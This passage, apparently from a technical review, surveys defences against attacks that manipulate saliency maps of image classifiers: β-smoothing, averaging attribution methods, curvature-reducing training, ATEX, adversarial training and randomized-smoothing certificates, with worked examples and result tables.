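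The high scores for AttnLRP also seem to conflict with A-SAGE, which left almost no similarity between the maps. A-SAGE allowed pixel changes eight times as large and changed the label, and either difference could explain the gap. On VGG-16, with no fixed limit on the change to the image, LRP was among the easiest methods to steer toward a target map. When Repetto and colleagues raised their limit from 1 to 16 levels, the AttnLRP maps moved further from the originals.

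## Which defences hold when the attacker knows about them?

Smoothing an attribution map, or averaging the maps of several methods, makes a targeted attack less accurate even if the attacker knows about the defence, but neither prevents manipulation. Researchers have tried to train networks whose maps are harder to change, but have mostly tested these networks with random noise, which is much weaker than an attack. Certificates hold against any attacker, but only for very small changes to the image.

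A defence can be tested in two ways. In the easier test, the attacker changes an image so that its plain map matches the target, and the defender then computes a different kind of map for the changed image. If this map resembles the one for the original image, the defence has undone the attack. In the harder test, the attacker knows how the defender computes the map and puts that map into the loss. A defence can pass the easier test and fail the harder one, which matters more because anyone who learns about a defence can repeat the search against it.

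A weak test can make even an undefended ReLU network look secure. Plain gradient descent stalls on such a network, so a tester who tried nothing else would wrongly conclude that nobody can manipulate its gradient map.

### Smoothing the map

Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) propose β-smoothing. The original network still classifies the image, but the defender computes the map on a copy that uses softplus with a small β in place of every ReLU. They find that a β of about one works well. The attacker's softplus copy uses β values from 10 to 100 because it has to stay close to the real network.

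The two-pixel network, which returns the value of the brighter pixel, illustrates the benefits and drawbacks of smoothing. The table gives pixel 1's share of the saliency map for the original image, the manipulated image and a third image in which pixel 1 is clearly brighter.

| Network | Original (1.01, 1.00) | Manipulated (1.00, 1.01) | Clear case (0.60, 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 | 1 |
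| Softplus, β = 100 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1.000 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.881 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.502 | 0.498 | 0.550 |

At β = 10, the manipulation hardly changes the map, but the map is also less informative. At β = 1, the map gives both pixels almost equal scores, even for the third image, where the real network's output depends only on pixel 1.

#### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attacker can move the gradient map of a softplus network while keeping the output constant:

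$$\|h(x)-h(x_{adv})\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{max}|\,d(x,x_{adv})\;\le\;\beta C\,d(x,x_{adv})$$

Here $h$ is the gradient scaled to length 1, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path between the two images along the surface of constant output. $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest curvature of that surface near the original image, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the network's weights. The gradient is always perpendicular to the surface, so it turns only as fast as the surface bends, and its total turn is at most the largest curvature times the length of the path. A smaller β makes the surface bend less.

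A similar calculation works for the two-pixel network. Pixel 1's share of the map changes by at most $\beta/4$ per unit of change in $x_1-x_2$, and the manipulation changes this difference by 0.02. The share can therefore change by at most 0.5 at β = 100 and 0.05 at β = 10. The actual changes in the table are 0.462 and 0.050, both close to these limits.

For a deep network, the bound is much less informative. In the proof, $C$ comes from multiplying together the norms of every layer's weights, so it can be very large. Two maps of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, so the bound rules nothing out unless $\beta C d$ is below 2. Halving $\beta$ halves the bound, but lowering it from 2,000 to 1,000 still rules nothing out.

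The distance $d$ along the surface can also be much longer than the straight line between the images, so two images that look alike may be far apart by this measure. The theorem also requires the gradient to have a minimum length. If the class score hardly depends on the pixels, the gradient is short, and a small change to the image can completely change the gradient's direction.

The theorem also covers only the gradient map and an exactly constant output, whereas real attacks let the output vary slightly. Dombrowski and colleagues (2020) remove the requirement that the output stay constant. If the norm of the second derivatives never exceeds $H^*$, the unscaled gradient map changes by at most $H^*$ times the length of any path between the original image $x$ and the manipulated image $x_{adv}$. The shortest path is a straight line, so the change is at most $H^*\|x_{adv}-x\|$.

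#### Attacks on smoothed maps

Smoothing worked against images manipulated to change the plain maps, which is an easier test than an attack on the smoothed maps. When Dombrowski and colleagues lowered β for these images, they recovered the original maps for all the methods they considered. Adding more noise in SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of the image, had the same effect.

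They also tested attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps. For the gradient and LRP, they ran 100 targeted attacks on the plain map, on SmoothGrad with 10 noisy copies, and on the β-smoothed map with β = 0.8. In most runs, the smoothed maps ended up further from their targets than the plain maps did, as measured by MSE, SSIM and PCC. Smaller image changes do not explain this resistance, since the changes were at least as large as those in the attacks on the plain maps. A comparison across all six explanation methods gave the same result for β-smoothing.

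The size of the benefit is hard to judge because the results are scatter plots without averages, and the attacks on β-smoothing may have been too short. For five of the six methods, these attacks took 200 or 500 steps, while most attacks on plain maps took 1,500, so longer attacks might have come closer to the target. However, the attacks on SmoothGrad took 1,500 steps, with higher learning rates than the attacks on plain maps, and SmoothGrad was about as robust as β-smoothing. Short attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

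β-smoothing costs the defender much less than SmoothGrad. It takes one forward and one backward pass, while SmoothGrad takes one of each for every noisy copy.

#### Does a smoothed map explain the right network?

Rieger and Hansen object that β-smoothing uses one network to classify the image and another to explain the result, which they say defeats the purpose of the explanation. The two-pixel network supports their objection. For the original image, the real network returns 1.01, but the copy with β = 1 returns about 1.70, so the copy's map correctly explains the 1.70 rather than the 1.01 that the user receives.

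A second theorem by Dombrowski and colleagues gives a partial answer. For a network with a single layer, the β-smoothed gradient equals the average of the real network's gradients over infinitely many noisy copies of the image. The smoothed map can therefore be read as describing how the real network behaves around the image. They did not prove this for deeper networks, but they observed that β-smoothing and SmoothGrad produce visually similar maps.

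Even where the theorem applies, a small β can mean averaging over a very wide area. In the two-pixel network, β = 10 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.12 on each pixel, and β = 1 to about 1.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 1.2 exceeds the whole range from black to white. The map then mainly reflects the network's behaviour on images that look nothing like the one being explained. The figures do not apply to VGG-16, because a deep network's weights change the relation between β and the noise level, but stability still conflicts with detail there.

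#### Changes that do more than add to pixels

The attacks described so far are additive, meaning that the attacker adds a small number to each pixel value. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) found in *On Smoothed Explanations* that smoothed explanations are robust mainly against additive attacks. They could still manipulate these explanations by combining additive and non-additive changes.

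Slight shifts and rotations are typical non-additive changes. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but along a sharp edge between black and white it changes pixel values from 0 to 1. This makes the distance between the two images large, so a bound that grows with this distance allows a large change in the saliency map.

Ajalloeian and colleagues also found that smoothed maps were better than plain gradient maps in some settings and worse in others. A developer who adopts smoothing for security may therefore get worse explanations.

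### Averaging the maps of several methods

Rieger and Hansen leave the network unchanged and average the maps from the gradient, guided backpropagation and LRP. They first scale each map so that its scores add up to one. Since attacks on one method transfer poorly to another, an attacker should find it hard to manipulate all three maps at once.

They support this with an identity from statistics. Let $h_1,\dots,h_J$ be the maps of $J$ methods, $\bar h$ their average and $h^*$ a hypothetical true explanation. Then

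$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j\|h_j-h^*\|^2=\|\bar h-h^*\|^2+\frac{1}{J}\sum_j\|h_j-\bar h\|^2$$

The average map's squared error is therefore never larger than the mean squared error of the individual methods, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. Suppose a pixel's true score is 0 and an attack raises one method's score to 0.3 while the other two stay at 0. The mean squared error of the three methods is 0.03. Their average score is 0.1, which has a squared error of 0.01.

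This protection works only if the attacker does not move the methods together. If all three scores rise to 0.3, the methods agree perfectly and the average has the same squared error as each method, 0.09. The identity therefore gives no guarantee against an attacker who puts the average into the loss, and only an experiment can show how well the defence works.

Rieger and Hansen ran this experiment. The attacker knew which methods went into the average and in what proportions.

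| Map under attack | Correlation with the target | Top-10% overlap | Image MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single methods (range of four) | 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.40 to 0.49 | 0.0027 to 0.0110 |
| Average of three methods | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The attack moved the average toward the target but fell well short of a close match. At a correlation of 0.54, the target accounts for 29% of the variation in the manipulated map, compared with 55% or more for the single methods. The overlap of 0.24 is still more than twice the 0.10 expected for unrelated maps.

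The comparison is not entirely fair, because the attack on the average also changed the images least. Its typical pixel change was about 70% as large as in the attack on the gradient and about a third as large as in the attack on guided backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen take the smaller change as a sign that averaging removes weaknesses an attacker could exploit. But it could also mean that the attacker changed the images less than a viewer would have tolerated. Attacking every method with the same limit on the image change would show which interpretation is right.

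The results are less encouraging against the attack that empties a central square. The average kept more of the square's score than any single method did, but the attack still removed 86% of that score, which is probably enough for an attacker who wants to hide a feature.

Averaging does not seem to make maps less plausible to people. On photographs in which ten people had marked the important areas, the averaged maps had a cosine similarity of 0.63 to 0.66 with the markings, depending on the network, compared with 0.45 to 0.47 for the plain gradient. But agreement with people is weak evidence about the network, since a network may rely on something that people would never mark.

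Rieger and Hansen also consider a defender who keeps the choice of method secret or picks one at random. Secrecy fails once the attacker learns which method the defender uses. If the defender picks at random from a known list, the attacker's task is much the same as attacking the average.

### Training a network whose maps are harder to move

Smoothing and averaging don't change the network's curvature. Other defences reduce the curvature during training, which should help every attribution method that depends on it. But the defender has to retrain the network, often with some loss of accuracy.

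#### Weight decay, softplus and a curvature penalty

In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues test three changes to training:

- Weight decay pulls all the weights toward zero, which makes each kink in a ReLU network less sharp.
- Softplus activations replace the ReLUs for classification as well as for explanation, so the map explains the network that made the prediction.
- A Hessian penalty adds $\zeta\|H\|^2$ to the loss for each training image, where $H$ holds the second derivatives and $\zeta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

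They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, then added Gaussian noise to the 10,000 test images and correlated the gradient maps before and after. The noise has a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, or about 6 brightness levels. The table shows some of their results.

| Training | Accuracy | Correlation of maps under noise |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.8% | 0.32 |
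| ReLU, weight decay of 0.0005 | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| ReLU, weight decay of 0.005 | 86.1% | 0.62 |
| Softplus with β = 10, weight decay of 0.0005 | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| Softplus with β = 0.5, weight decay of 0.005 | 77.6% | 0.85 |
| Softplus with β = 10, no weight decay, Hessian penalty of 0.00001 | 85.6% | 0.84 |
| Softplus with β = 10, no weight decay, Hessian penalty of 0.001 | 82.4% | 0.94 |

Moderate weight decay improves both accuracy and stability, so developers have little reason to leave it out. The Hessian penalty raises the correlation from 0.32 to 0.84 with almost no loss of accuracy compared with the first network, but the resulting network is 3 points less accurate than the best one in the table. Very small values of β reduce accuracy much more.

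A low β does not guarantee protection by itself. Rescaling a softplus network's weights and biases can exactly offset a change in β, so training could in principle undo the smoothing by enlarging the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues checked for this and found that the weights stayed about the same size.

They also prove an upper limit on the Hessian norm that depends on the weights and the activation function. For a fully connected network with six layers, each with a weight norm of 5, and softplus with β = 10, the largest term in this limit is about $6\times10^8$. The Hessian norms they measured on their own networks ranged from about 500 to less than 1. The limit explains why smaller weights help, but it's much too loose to serve as a guarantee.

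The experiments do not show whether these networks resist a targeted attack. Dombrowski and colleagues describe the noisy images as "adversarially perturbed", but they did not design the noise to change the saliency maps. Results for LRP suggest that a method can be stable under noise and still easy to steer. On the first network in the table, LRP maps had a correlation of 0.91 under noise, the highest of five methods. Yet LRP was among the easiest methods to steer in Rieger and Hansen's experiment, which used a different network.

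Wang et al. (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, also add a penalty during training, but theirs applies only to the sharpest curvature, whereas the Hessian penalty applies to curvature in every direction. Their second defence needs no retraining and averages maps over random points near the image. They report that both defences consistently improved robustness on a range of image models.

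#### Training along and across the map

*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* introduces a method called ATEX, which fine-tunes an existing network without computing second derivatives:

1. For each training image, compute the SmoothGrad map and treat it as a direction in the space of images.
2. Move the image a little way along this direction and record the original network's prediction there.
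3. Move the result a little further, in a random direction perpendicular to the map.
4. Train the new network to give the same prediction after the perpendicular move as before it.

If no move perpendicular to the map changes the output, the gradient has no component in those directions, so it still points along the map. For a map of $(1,0)$ in the two-pixel case, step 4 would train the network to ignore pixel 2. An attacker could then make the gradient longer or shorter, but couldn't turn it toward $(0,1)$.

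The weakness is in step 3, because training uses random perpendicular directions, whereas an attacker looks for the most damaging one. The experiments used images of 28 by 28 pixels, which have 783 independent directions perpendicular to the map. A colour image for VGG-16 has more than 150,000, so random samples cover that space far more thinly.

Unlike the 2020 experiments, those for ATEX included a targeted attack, in which the attacker tried to raise the score in a randomly placed square of 5 by 5 pixels. The table shows how similar the maps stayed to the originals. The figures in brackets are for a network that used only softplus. Each row is for a separate network, trained for the limit on image change given in that row. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and MNIST contains handwritten digits.

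| Limit on the change | Rank correlation, FashionMNIST | Overlap of top pixels, FashionMNIST | Overlap of top pixels, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.746 (0.698) | 0.717 (0.671) | 0.699 (0.732) |
| 0.04 | 0.708 (0.618) | 0.681 (0.577) | 0.719 (0.708) |
| 0.08 | 0.710 (0.540) | 0.667 (0.502) | 0.766 (0.678) |

ATEX kept the maps steadier than softplus alone did in eight of the nine comparisons, and its advantage was largest for the strongest attacks. As the limit rose, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 86.7% on FashionMNIST but stayed at about 99% on MNIST.

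These scores measure distance from the original map and leave out the attacker's gain, which is the score inside the square. A map could keep two thirds of its top pixels and still highlight all 25 pixels the attacker chose. The test also uses small greyscale pictures, and its target is a region rather than a whole map.

The paper argues that softplus activations cannot be a sufficient defence, because the 2019 attack already used softplus and succeeded. This overlooks β, which sets how sharp the softplus is. The attack used a sharp softplus to imitate a ReLU network, while β-smoothing uses a much gentler one. The comparison in the table is better evidence that ATEX adds protection.

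#### Adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training protects the predicted label. At each step, an attack searches for a small change to the training image that raises the classification loss, and the network learns to classify the changed image correctly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* examines how this training affects gradient maps and adds a smoothing block near the start of the network. The block blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals.

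Under Gaussian noise, adversarial training kept gradient maps closer to the originals, and the smoothing block brought them closer still. The drawbacks were considerable. ImageNette, the third dataset below, is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

| Images | Accuracy: ordinary / adversarial / with smoothing | Output-side instability: ordinary / adversarial / with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
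| FashionMNIST | 89.9% / 79.9% / 80.3% | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% / 80.5% / 80.8% | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% / 70.8% / 66.6% | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |

Few developers would give up 30 percentage points of accuracy for a steadier map. Output-side instability also matters here because it compares the change in the gradient map with the change in the logits, and a targeted attacker wants to change the map a lot while changing the output little. By this measure, the defended networks did slightly worse than ordinary ones on all three datasets, even with the smoothing block.

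However, this ratio can rise even if the map moves no more than before, because adversarial training makes the logits steadier and so shrinks the denominator. A targeted attack on these networks would settle the question, but the main experiments test the maps with random noise.

In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a training loss that penalises any difference between an image's Grad-CAM map before and after an adversarial change, and rewards maps that match a reference region. This increased training time by 16%. But they choose the adversarial changes to raise the classification loss, so the network never trains on images that an attacker has optimised to change the map without changing the label.

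Chen and colleagues also point out that a network with stable maps may still rely on the wrong features. A defence can make maps resistant to manipulation without making them truthful. For example, if a chest X-ray classifier depends on a hospital's marker, a perfectly stable map could still highlight the lungs.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change to the image up to a given size can alter the map in a given way, regardless of the attacker's knowledge or method. An experiment can show only that the attacks tested did not work.

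*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) provides the most general certificate for pixel scores. It works with any attribution method, which it treats as a black box. The defender computes a map for each of many noisy copies of the image and marks every pixel in each map as important or unimportant. Each pixel then gets the label it received most often. For each pixel, the certificate gives how large a change to the image would have to be before its label could flip.

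For a two-way label and Gaussian noise, the standard result for randomized smoothing puts this size at

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p$ is the probability of the more common label under the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Sizes are L2 distances. The proof rests on the fact that the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap so much that the majority label cannot differ between them. Since the defender estimates $p$ from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

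If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, or 64 brightness levels, a pixel that counts as important in 99% of the noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.58. The radius falls to 0.06 for a pixel that counts as important in 60% of them, so pixels near the dividing line between important and unimportant get almost no protection.

Even the larger radius is small compared with the changes made by the attacks described here. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by one brightness level gives an L2 distance of 1.5, and changing them by 8 levels, the limit in Ghorbani and colleagues' main examples, gives 12.2. To certify a label against a change of 12.2 at 99% agreement, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of about 5.2, more than five times the range from black to white, which would leave no useful map. A radius of 0.58,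 spread evenly over the image, allows a change of about 0.4 levels per value, and saving the image as an ordinary file would round such a change away.

A certificate gives a size below which no change can succeed, but an attacker who makes larger changes might still fail. It can also rule out some targets. If it covers a group of important pixels in the middle of the map, no change within the radius can produce a target in which they are unimportant. But it does not protect the order of the scores, because the defender discards that order when reducing the map to two labels. It also does not show whether the original map was a good explanation.

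Anani and colleagues describe their framework as the first to guarantee the robustness of individual pixels for any black-box explanation method. Other certificates for explanations existed earlier, and their paper, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, cites one that Levine, Singla and Feizi published in 2019. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* averages the map over uniformly distributed noise, much like the second defence by Wang et al., and certifies the averaged map as a whole. It measures similarity by cosine, on which even unrelated maps can score high, so only a very high guaranteed value rules out a match with the attacker's target.

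Some certificates for "stable" explanations don't limit how an attacker can change the explanation by altering pixels. Here, an explanation is a set of features, such as patches of the image, that is sufficient for the prediction. The certificate guarantees that revealing a few more features of the same, unaltered image to the classifier will not change its prediction.
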